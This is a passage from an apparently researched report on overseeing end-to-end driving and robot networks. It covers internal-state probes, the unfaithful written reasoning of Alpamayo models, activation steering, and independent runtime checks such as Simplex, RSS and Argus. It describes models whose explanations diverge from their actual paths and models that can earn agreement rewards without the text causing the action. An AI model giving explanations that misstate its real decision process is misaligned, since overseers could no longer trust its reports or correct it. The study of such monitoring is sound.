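If the network is split at some layer, the early layers compute the internal state h = f₁(x) and the later layers compute the action u = f₂(h, g). A readout r turns h into something a person can understand, such as the distance to a cyclist. The readout can serve the same purpose as z in a modular car only if it passes three tests.

- Accuracy: r(h) matches the scene, including in unusual scenes.
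- Dependence: the action changes when the part of h that r reads changes.
- Replacement: if someone edits h so that r reports a different scene, the network acts as it would in that scene.

Overseeing the car requires accuracy and dependence, and intervening also requires replacement. In a modular car, the design provides dependence and replacement, because the planner receives information about the scene only through z. In a fused network, researchers have to establish both by experiment.

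### Objects on a display

The usual tool for reading an internal state is a probe, a small function that researchers train on h after the network itself is finished. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots, uses a linear probe,

r(h) = Wᵀh + b,

and fits W and b to examples for which the researchers already know the right answer.

A probe has to combine many numbers because a single number rarely represents a concept on its own. According to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a robot's network represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number carries parts of several quantities. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate these quantities by rewriting h as a combination of directions from a set larger than the number of entries in h. Almost all the directions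 are inactive at any moment, and people then look for the meaning of each one.

Some driving models produce their own readouts, such as UniAD's boxes and map. Alpamayo 2 Super, a vision-language-action model released in 2026, can draw boxes around the objects it mentions. Its developer, NVIDIA, reports an overlap of 0.71 with the correct boxes, where 1 is a perfect match. A general vision-language model of similar size scored 0.17.

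These scores measure only accuracy, and a readout can be accurate even when the action does not depend on the information it reads. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examined five vision-language-action models for robots. In the late layers of each model, a linear probe identified the kind of instruction the robot had received, such as normal, empty or negated, with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when one of the models, π0.5, was told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. The same model did use the instruction when the scene left the task open. In one set of such tasks, its success rate fell from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent without an instruction. The probe would be correct in both cases, so a person reading it could not tell whether the instruction affected the robot's action.

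An autoencoder's reconstruction can also lose a small part of the internal state that the robot needs. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's internal state over the 50 positions that make up a planned movement, then rebuilt it from an autoencoder's directions. The rebuilt state still accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

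A car could fail in a similar way behind the cyclist. Suppose the network's internal state contains the gap to the cyclist and the car's recent speed. The display shows the gap, but the planned speed copies the recent speed. As long as car and cyclist both travel at 13 km/h, nobody will notice a problem. If the cyclist slows to 5 km/h, the display correctly shows the 10-metre gap shrinking, but the car continues at 13 km/h and hits the cyclist after 4.5 seconds. Because the display and the trajectory depend on different parts of the internal state, a passenger can't tell from seeing the cyclist on the screen whether the car will brake.

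An engineer could look for this fault by erasing the gap from h and checking whether the path changes. If it does not, the car may be ignoring the cyclist, or the network may keep a second copy of the gap elsewhere. Copies seem to be common. Grant and colleagues found that switching off one feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the model. Removing the cyclist from the camera images removes every copy at once, but this shows only whether the car responds to cyclists, not whether it responds to the number on the display.

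### Forcing the decision through named concepts

A concept bottleneck closes the other routes. Designers make the network compute a short list of named concepts c and let the action depend on nothing else about the scene:

c = f₁(x), u = f₂(c, g).

In the cyclist scene, the list might contain the gap, the cyclist's speed, the type of line and the distance to the nearest oncoming car. An engineer could change only "solid" to "dashed" to find out whether the car is waiting because of the line. This design guarantees dependence and replacement, as in a modular car, but developers can still train both halves together.

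When a bottleneck restricts the car to a fixed list of decisions, the car loses any detail the list leaves out. For example, the labelling scheme in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) has seven decisions about speed and eight about steering. Adding "none" to each gives 8 × 9 = 72 combinations, or somewhat more if left and right count separately. If the path depended only on one of these combinations, "nudge out of the lane to the left" would not settle whether the car should pass a cyclist at a distance of half a metre or a metre and a half. Alpamayo-R1 avoids this loss by letting the path depend on the images as well, so it has no bottleneck.

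Designers can pass on more detail by using exact numbers instead of categories, but training may then encode other, hidden information in those numbers. A network might learn to output the gap as 10.0 metres when the lane line is solid and 10.1 when it is dashed, because this helps the later layers drive. Either reading would be accurate enough for any person, but an engineer who corrected 10.1 to 10.0 would unknowingly also change the planner's input from a dashed line to a solid one.

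Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set out the same condition for models that write their reasoning. If o is what the car observes, z₁ a description of the scene, z₂ a justification, z₃ a manoeuvre and a the path, the strict form is

p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₂) p(a | z₃).

Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" at z₃ must then produce a right turn, with no way for the images to restore the original plan. Foutter and colleagues consider this impractical to train for directly, so they trained a critic that checks whether the written steps agree with the scene, with each other and with the path, and used its scores as a reward. The resulting planner scored 4 per cent higher on faithfulness than one trained with an existing method for matching reasoning to action. It was also 1.6 times as responsive as a leading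 model when the researchers altered rare scenes.

A model that meets the strict condition provably passes all these checks. Passing them does not show that a model meets the condition, because a network can write a perfectly consistent account and still compute the path by another route.

### How Alpamayo learned to give reasons

Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation before it plans each path. A language model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes the explanation. A second network then plans a path for about the next six seconds from the language model's internal state, which covers the images and the motion as well as the text.

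NVIDIA based the training explanations on recorded drives. An annotator first watches the two seconds before a chosen moment, usually half a second before the car changes its behaviour, and lists what might have influenced the driver. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from the fixed list, and writes a reason that uses only the causes already listed. This keeps the label from citing events the driver could not yet have seen. People checked only about a tenth of the labels. Vision-language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the rest by a similar procedure.

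CARE-Drive objects that such training does not show that reasons influence decisions, because whoever writes the label already knows what the driver did. A driver who follows the cyclist out of habit and one who follows because of the double line would probably get the same label, "follow the cyclist because the line is solid". The annotators also discard recordings of illegal driving, which may include those in which drivers crossed the line to overtake.

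Automatic labelling also introduces errors. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to map which objects in a scene were influencing the car, and human reviewers had to correct at least one item in 46 per cent of 3,189 maps. These maps are more detailed than Alpamayo's labels, so the figure does not directly apply to Alpamayo. In NVIDIA's own check, its structured labels scored 132.8 per cent higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 graded the labels and agreed with human graders 92 per cent of the time.

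After training the model on the labels, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the text and the path agree. One reward came from a large model that graded the explanation against the label from 0 to 5. Another used simple rules to check the path against the manoeuvre in the text, and was 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise. A third penalised unsafe paths. The table gives the results for a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model.

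| Training | Explanation grade | Text and path agree | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for the explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reward for agreement added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With safety reward added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the explanations improved the text but made it match the car's driving less closely, so a good explanation is a poor guide to what the car will do. Rewarding agreement between the text and the driving fixed this. But a network can earn that reward either by driving as it has written or by writing what it was going to do anyway, and the score is the same for both.

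Learning to explain also improved the driving. In difficult recorded scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* reports a path error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a version that learned only paths. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent for the paths-only version. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a change well within the margin of error. Writing the explanation took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each plan.

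Two successors followed in 2026. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters, like the released version of the first model, and Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion. NVIDIA renamed the first model Alpamayo 1.

| Model | Path error, difficult scenes | Simulated driving score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 1.22 m | 0.73 | not listed |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 0.414 |
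| Alpamayo 2 Super | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 0.433 |

Most of the improvement came with Alpamayo 1.5. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on the same reasoning test. NVIDIA's introduction to Alpamayo 2 Super gives no figure for agreement between text and path.

Alpamayo 2 Super can also write labels for new recordings. It normally receives the path that the car went on to take. If a recording has no future path, NVIDIA instructs users to have the model predict one and then give it that prediction as though it were the observed motion. The model then explains a path it has already chosen. This is harmless for sorting videos, but the labels are weak evidence about why the model chose that path.

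### Whether the written reason moves the car

Researchers can settle part of the dispute by changing the text and leaving the images alone. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) did this with four driving models. The researchers altered the reasoning each model had written and had the model compute a new path from the altered text. Because any change of wording can disturb a network a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they also measured the shift with the camera images blanked. The table shows the average shift in the path, in metres, for the three models they tested on the same collection of drives.

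| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Text replaced by meaningless filler | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Decision negated by a template | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Decision rewritten to a different one | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

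AutoVLA needs some text in the usual place but is much less sensitive to what the text means. The fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly. Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to meaning. Its largest shift is 19 per cent of the shift caused by blanking the cameras, which is not negligible given how drastic that change is. The same edit moved the car's position at the end of the path by 2.09 metres. That would be about enough to pull out around the cyclist if it were all sideways, or a little over half a second of driving at 13 km/h if it were all forwards.

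Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's explanation barely changed its path, while a false explanation changed it noticeably. This suggests that the model can compute its path from the images alone, and that the explanation is an additional input that can alter the path. If so, the text only weakly passes the dependence test, and the decision does not pass through it as it does through z in a modular car.

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the models' unedited explanations matched their paths. When a model wrote that it would move left or right, they checked whether its path ended on that side. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about chance level. AutoVLA's matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one collection of drives and 66 of 74 from another, even though its path hardly depends on what the explanation says. Alpamayo-1.5's path depends somewhat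 on its explanation but often goes the other way. An overseer who checked only whether the text and path agree could wrongly conclude that AutoVLA's explanations determine its path.

The two tests measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict NVIDIA's agreement score of 0.85. NVIDIA's score covers speed as well as steering, includes scenes in which the car goes straight, and comes from the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had not gone through reinforcement learning. Their measure is also crude, because a car that moves right around a parked truck and then returns to its lane may finish on either side of its starting line. Many of Alpamayo's statements about moving sideways may concern small manoeuvres of this kind, since the paths that went with "left" and "right" typically ended only 0.01 metres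 apart for Alpamayo-1.5, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA. The 84 mismatches therefore probably include some paths that did what the text described. Even so, NVIDIA's score measures only whether the text and the path agree, not whether the text causes the path.

Manalu and colleagues also edited images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, so the text does depend on the images. However, the planned path did not always change with the explanation. Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but it planned nearly the same path as before. In the cyclist scene, an engineer who deleted the cyclist might similarly read "the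 road is clear, accelerate" above a path that still moves at 13 km/h.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare Alpamayo's explanations before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The paths often improved where the explanation had stayed the same or become worse. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general ones on questions about cause and effect in traffic. The best answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than chance. A model's score did not predict how well it adjusted its path when the researchers described a changed scene. Still, written reasoning improved Alpamayo's driving, and a model can benefit from learning to explain even if it does not use the explanation later.

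### Editing activations in robots

Researchers can also skip the words and change the internal state itself. With a linear probe for one quantity, r(h) = wᵀh + b, the smallest edit that moves the reading to a chosen value r* is

Δh = (r* − r(h)) w / ‖w‖².

This guarantees a new reading. The replacement test is whether the machine then behaves accordingly, and most of the evidence on that comes from robot arms.

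Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, were the first to steer such models in this way. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ,

where the weights aᵢ depend on the input and the vectors wᵢ do not. Because the robot's network started out as a language model, the researchers could look up which words each vector favours. They picked 10 or 20 vectors that favour words such as "fast" or "slow" and held their weights at a constant value while the robot worked. They did not retrain anything.

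In ten simulated household tasks, the "fast" vectors made the robot's gripper move 27.73 per cent further on average than the "slow" ones. On a real arm, vectors for "low" produced the lowest path when the robot carried a toy penguin to a basket, and vectors for "slow" produced the smallest movements when it carried a toy seal to a plate. Both worked better than adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction, but the vectors for "high" and "fast" made little difference compared with no edit. The speed result on the real arm is also indirect, because the arm carried out only the unedited commands while the researchers recorded what the edited network would have done.

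The side effects arise partly because the vectors don't have a single, fixed meaning. Häon and colleagues note that a group of "slow" vectors may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector for "up" can behave differently in another model or task. An edit of fixed strength can also be too strong at one moment and too weak at the next. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this with a controller that adjusts the strength while the robot moves. In one task, the controller kept the gripper high enough to clear an obstacle and still let the robot close a door.

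Much larger edits can give much stronger control. Grant and colleagues recorded a robot model's internal state during one task and inserted it while the robot was looking at another scene with a different instruction. In simulation, π0.5 followed the movements of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. The method was much less reliable in two other models, SmolVLA (52.1 per cent) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0 per cent). A real arm followed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials when the transfer was in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only one of 48 trials with a random edit of the same size.

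The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With the edit, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and either picked up the wrong block or closed on empty air. Without the edit, it went to the object. The edit had changed the robot's behaviour by cutting it off from its visual input. A car given the internal state from an earlier overtaking manoeuvre might similarly pull 2 metres to the left whether or not anything was coming.

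A narrower edit looks more promising. Some of these models process images and language in one pathway and generate movements in another. Grant and colleagues gave no instruction and edited only the first pathway, at the positions where the instruction would have been. Four of the five models chose the right goal again, while random edits of the same kind did not work. This edit resembles replacing the goal g more than replacing a perceived object, so it offers a new way to give instructions but does not recover z.

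### On the road and in the laboratory

A passenger could make little use of any of this while the car is moving. An Alpamayo explanation of 40 tokens is roughly 30 words and takes seven or eight seconds to read. At 99 milliseconds per plan, the model could produce about 75 new plans in that time. While the car waits behind the cyclist, the passenger has time to read the explanation, but it may not give the real reason for the wait, and rewriting it would shift the car's path by an amount that nobody can predict well.

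A more realistic option is a setting chosen before the trip, such as a dial for "slower" or "more room for cyclists" that acts on the internal state. A passenger who could see the effect and change the setting would have the kind of influence that Baum and Laux count as intervention. For controlling speed, though, an ordinary cap is more dependable than a dial, because the vectors for "slow" may represent something else after the next retraining. A dial would be useful mainly for behaviour that no simple limit can express, such as how patiently the car follows other traffic, and nobody has yet shown that a dial can control such behaviour.

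Developers have more time and can repeat a test thousands of times. They could replace the solid line with a dashed one in the images, remove the cyclist, or set the car's recent speed to zero in the internal state, to find out whether a car that waits is responding to the law, the cyclist or its own recent speed. They could then decide which recordings to collect or which reward to change. An outside assessor could run the same tests, but would need the parameters or at least a way to insert edited text and images. University researchers could test Alpamayo because NVIDIA has published its parameters, which makers of commercial cars rarely do.

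Results from one network may not hold for the version in the car. NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in data centres, which developers use to train smaller networks for vehicles. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, points out that a faster model may keep the improved driving but lose the reasoning that reflects how it decides. A maker that relies on a model's reasoning to investigate accidents would have to repeat the tests on the smaller network and after each retraining.

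## Independent checks on the actions the network proposes

An independent check is a separate component that examines the network's output rather than its internal state. It accepts, alters or rejects each action the network proposes before the car carries it out. People write its rules in advance, and retraining the network does not change them. But the check needs a description of the scene to evaluate an action, and a fused network does not supply one.

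### From proposal to action

The arrangement comes from control engineering. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs a machine and a simple one takes over when the machine gets close to an unsafe state. Nobody can fully verify the complex controller, but engineers can verify the simple one. Designs of this kind are known as runtime assurance. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, adapt the idea to cars with learned planners. Sha is one of the co-authors. Their procedure has five steps:

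1. The network proposes an action, such as a path for the next few seconds.
2. The check estimates the state of the scene and tests the action against a set of constraints, for instance that the path must not touch an obstacle.
3. If the action meets the constraints, the car carries it out.
4. If it doesn't, the check sends the constraints to the network, which plans again.
5. If the new plan also fails, the car carries out a fallback, usually braking to a stop.

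Earlier versions switched to the fallback as soon as an action failed the test. Bansal and colleagues prove that the car will always carry out an action that meets the constraints, provided that the test never passes a bad action, a safe fallback is always available, and the check is working in the conditions it was designed for. The proof does not depend on the network's parameters, so retraining cannot invalidate it, but the difficulty lies in making sure these assumptions hold.

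People choose which rules the check enforces, how close to a violation the car may come before the check acts, and what the fallback is. An engineer can change any of these without retraining the network. Guan and colleagues write that a check that is too strict makes the car freeze or crawl, while one that is too lax filters out very little. Frequent emergency braking also makes rear-end collisions more likely. They want developers to publish what triggers a check, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress and comfort, because a planner's flaws can be hard to see when a good filter corrects them.

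An independent check lets people block actions the network proposes, but not choose among the actions the check permits. For example, when a car is behind a cyclist and the oncoming lane is empty, following and overtaking can both satisfy every rule about collisions, so the check passes whichever one the network proposes. If engineers add a rule against crossing a solid line, the check will block any overtaking that crosses one. But if the network keeps proposing to follow the cyclist, no such rule can make the car overtake.

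### A minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote such rules as formulas in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They worked at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance technology to carmakers and would benefit from a standard based on its model. The model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is based on an interpretation of the legal duty of care in which a driver must allow for reasonable mistakes by other people, but not for everything that is physically possible.

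Its simplest rule gives the minimum distance between a vehicle and the one ahead:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- d, the minimum safe distance between the two vehicles
- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front vehicles
- ρ, the rear vehicle's response time
- a, the most the rear vehicle may accelerate during that time
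- b_min, the least braking the rear vehicle must then apply
- b_max, the hardest braking it has to expect from the front vehicle.

The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front vehicle travels while stopping.

Suppose the car approaches the cyclist at 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second) while the cyclist rides at 13 km/h (3.61 metres per second). Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a 2, b_min 4 and b_max 8, all three in metres per second squared. Then

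d = 4.17 + 0.25 + 10.89 − 0.81 = 14.5 metres.

If the car is only 10 metres behind, the situation counts as dangerous under the model, and within half a second the car must start braking at 4 metres per second squared or more until the distance is safe again. Once it has slowed to 13 km/h, the minimum safe distance falls to 3.9 metres and the check allows it to follow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way never hits the vehicle ahead, as long as that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than b_max.

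At higher speeds, the minimum gap between cars depends heavily on these constants. For two cars at 108 km/h, the values above require a gap of 79 metres. If the rear car must brake by at least 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum drops to 39 metres. If it brakes by 4 m/s² but has to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, the minimum rises to 135 metres, which would make normal motorway traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values define what road users may assume about each other. A public authority could then tighten a rule for every car on the road without knowing about the networks inside them.

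The formula applies to any planner, fused or modular, but it needs the cyclist's distance and speed, and errors in those measurements can make its result wrong. A check that measured the gap as 15 metres when it was 10 would have approved the car's proposed action in the first example.

### Perception outside the network

In a modular car, the check could take these measurements from the scene description z. In a fused car, engineers have to build a second perception function, P′, which produces a description s from sensor data x′. A test V then compares the proposed action u with that description:

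s = P′(x′), V(s, u) = accept or reject.

The check restores the boundary between sensing and deciding, this time outside the network. People can read s, and an investigator can use a record such as "gap 10 metres, minimum 14.5" to see exactly why the check rejected a path. But the check also has the weakness of any modular system, because V cannot account for anything that P′ leaves out.

P′ can be much simpler than the perception a car needs for driving. An earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, Perception Simplex, looks only for the existence of obstacles and ignores what they are. It groups laser measurements by their geometry, without a learned model, and engineers can prove that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

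y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Take k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres as an example. The check is then certain to detect an obstacle one metre tall from 40 metres away, and one 60 centimetres tall from 20 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within those distances from 58 and 39 km/h respectively. Someone therefore has to decide how small an obstacle the guarantee should cover, and the car's top speed follows from that decision.

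Bansal and colleagues show why a check should usually not reuse what the network has already computed, even though doing so would save computation. If the check relies on a signal that also feeds the network's obstacle detection, a fault in that signal can make both fail. They therefore forbid such signals but allow the check to use the network's lane markings, on the grounds that lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed each other.

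That argument is less convincing for a fused network. The driving model in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, TransFuser++, is trained end to end and produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data. An error early in the network could make both the lane markings and the obstacles wrong, even though neither output depends on the other. Bansal and colleagues assume that the lane markings are correct. Their guarantee does not cover cases where both outputs are wrong, and they accept a somewhat higher risk in those cases than Perception Simplex would have.

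### When both parts miss the same hazard

The chance that both parts miss a hazard is

P(network misses) × P(check misses, given that the network has missed).

Suppose each part misses one hazard in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million. If the check misses a tenth of the hazards that the network misses, the rate is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

which is a hundred times as high. The correlation between the two kinds of error needed to produce this is only about 0.1.

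Testing the check by itself would not reveal the difference, because the check misses 1,000 out of a million hazards in both cases. The network also misses one of those 1,000 in one case and a hundred in the other. Engineers can find out which case they have only by examining the network's failures, and they would need about a million hazards to collect 1,000 failures.

An independent check and the network are likely to make some of the same errors, because scenes that are difficult for one system tend to be difficult for others. Fog can hide a pedestrian from every camera in the car, whichever program processes the images. Two learned systems may also lack training recordings of the same situations. A check that uses laser or radar measurements and a geometric method shares fewer errors with a camera-based network, though both may still miss a very low obstacle.

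How much testing a maker can save also depends on whether the systems fail independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death in a billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. They estimate that proving this by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles. With redundant sensing systems, they claim, about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough. The arithmetic works if errors are independent. Two systems that each fail in one hour out of 32,000 would then fail together in about one hour out of a billion. By the 3/n rule, a maker needs roughly 95,000 hours without a failure to support a rate of one in 32,000. But if one system fails in a tenth of the hours when the other does, they fail together in one hour out of 320,000.

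Retraining the network can change how often it and the check fail together, even though the check stays the same. A new release might miss fewer pedestrians in daylight, where the check would have caught the error, and more in fog, where the check is also weak. Joint failures would then become more common, even if the network's own error rate stayed at one in 1,000. After each release, the maker can therefore keep its evidence about the check itself but has to measure the rate of joint failures again.

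### Stopping for an obstacle the network missed

Bansal and colleagues tested their check in the CARLA driving simulator with a laser sensor that took two measurements a second. To make the network fail on demand, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each of three set-ups ten times in two situations.

With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs. Both Perception Simplex and the new design stopped the car every time. Neither finished the route, because each run ended once the car stopped.

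With the obstacle in the next lane, no cars crashed, but the checks slowed them down. The network alone finished all ten runs, in an average of 10.5 seconds. Perception Simplex, which has no lane information, braked for the harmless obstacle and finished only one run. The new design used the lane markings detected by the network to determine that the obstacle was in another lane, so it usually released the throttle without braking. It finished seven runs, in about 15 seconds each.

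TransFuser++ has no input for constraints from a check, so the researchers tested replanning with a different planner in another simulator, where the car finished 29 of 39 runs. A check on a fused network that accepts only a route command could likewise only pass a path or override it.

These are tests of the procedure more than of its safety on a road. There was no traffic, the weather was clear, and the researchers assumed that the sensors worked and the obstacles stood still. The guarantee extends to obstacles moving away from the car, including the cyclist ahead. It does not cover oncoming cars, so it would not apply to overtaking with traffic approaching.

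### Taking over and handing back

A fallback that only brakes leaves the car stopped in the road. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a rule-based driver that can steer around obstacles. Its monitor builds its own overhead view from the car's cameras and predicts where road users will be over the next three seconds. To allow for error, it enlarges the predicted outlines of other vehicles to as much as double their size. If the network's planned path looks dangerous in at least four of the last five assessments, the rule-based driver takes over, and it returns control after 20 assessments in a row without a hazard. It also takes over when the network has stopped the car for no good reason.

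In tests with three end-to-end systems on 240 simulated routes, Argus prevented 64 per cent of violations on average. The tests were repeated with perfect information from the simulator to learn how much the monitor's own perception mattered. The table gives the results for UniAD, the partly fused system that displays boxes and a map, on the 220 shorter routes.

| | UniAD alone | With Argus, camera perception | With Argus, perfect information |
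|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed without a violation | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
| Collisions per km | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| Missed stop signals per km | 1.51 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Unjustified stops per km | 2.30 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Better perception would help, but more than a third of the collisions remained even with perfect information, so the predictions and the fallback must also have failed. On the 20 longest routes, no system completed a route without a violation, with or without Argus. The rule-based driver also has an unrealistic advantage, because its speed formula assumes braking of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road.

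Perception also takes up most of the computing time. The monitor took about 365 milliseconds per assessment with camera perception, compared with 4 milliseconds with perfect information. The camera-based monitor was fast enough for UniAD, which took 535 milliseconds to produce each path, but too slow for a network that produces ten paths a second.

Across the three systems, Argus took over within the three seconds before 94 per cent of violations, but this figure does not show whether the fallback then prevented them. Sixty-four per cent of its takeovers were necessary. The balance between missed hazards and false alarms depends on the threshold, which a person chose. Wang and colleagues tried several thresholds with UniAD on ten routes.

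| Dangerous assessments needed for a takeover | Share of takeovers that were necessary | Share of violations preceded by a takeover | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest one | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 3 of the last 5 | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 4 of the last 5 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 of the last 5 | 57% | 67% | 20% |

These results are rough, because a difference of 10 percentage points amounts to a single route. They suggest that requiring one more assessment can make a useful check perform poorly.

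False alarms would be a much bigger problem in a car that drives well. UniAD alone crashed more than ten times per kilometre in these tests, so Argus had many real hazards to catch. With 64 per cent of takeovers necessary, there were about 0.56 unnecessary takeovers for each necessary one. If the network made dangerous mistakes a thousand times less often and the monitor raised false alarms at the same rate, there would be about 560 unnecessary takeovers for each necessary one. A check for a commercial car therefore needs a far lower rate of false alarms than one for a research model, and engineers may be tempted to achieve it by loosening the threshold.

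### What the companies build

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a driving model whose parts are trained together end to end and exchange learned vectors, as UniAD's do. The model also produces readable outputs: objects, their attributes and elements of the road map. A separate validation layer in the car uses such outputs to verify each path before the car follows it.

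Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the layer that tests every path against physical limits and traffic laws as independent and "a hard backstop". Waymo argues against "pure" end-to-end driving, in which a network turns camera images directly into steering, because people cannot easily find out how such a network reaches a decision. Waymo also moved away from the old modular design, replacing many small modules with a few large models because the modules had become impossible to maintain.

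The layer may not be fully independent. According to the December account, the part of the model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them, so one error could affect both. The August account describes the layer as AI-based and partly built with reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to verify than the simple component in a Simplex design. Neither account gives figures for how often the layer rejects paths or what share of the model's errors it misses. Waymo reports that its vehicles have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system and does not show how much the layer contributes.

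Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president for onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Axios points out that Waymo has more than 15 years of testing behind it, and that newer rivals would find it harder to meet the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt.

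The article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that rely on single networks. They argue that a large enough network can reason about the road much as a person does. Some also consider detailed maps unnecessary, and Tesla uses only cameras. They have a commercial interest too, because a car without laser sensors or maps is cheaper to build and can start work in a new city sooner. They also have a good argument that written rules are least useful in situations nobody foresaw. For example, a rule against entering the oncoming lane could trap a car behind a fallen tree. That is a reason to let a network drive instead of rules, but a company can do that and still check the actions the network proposes.

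NVIDIA sells that combination to carmakers. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes an end-to-end driving system, used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, that runs beside a "parallel classical safety stack", with duplicated sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* presents the same pairing for Alpamayo, the model that writes out its reasoning, as part of the wider Halos safety programme. A classical stack can check Alpamayo's path without relying on the written reasons, which is an advantage because those reasons are only loosely connected to the path.

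Little published evidence supports NVIDIA's check. Kani cites the CLA's award as the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. Euro NCAP assesses crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, but does not measure how often a classical stack corrects an end-to-end planner. NVIDIA also runs a laboratory that inspects and certifies how other companies have integrated Halos, so it supplies the driving model, the check and part of the inspection.

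### A check that needs no perception

Some checks avoid shared blind spots because they use no information about the scene. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose AI models drove a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in an empty car park. The model received camera images and sent commands, each with a direction, a speed and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. If the time ran out before a new command arrived, the car braked. The software also rejected any requested speed above 3.5 metres per second and shut the system down if the measured speed stayed above 6 metres per second for half a second.

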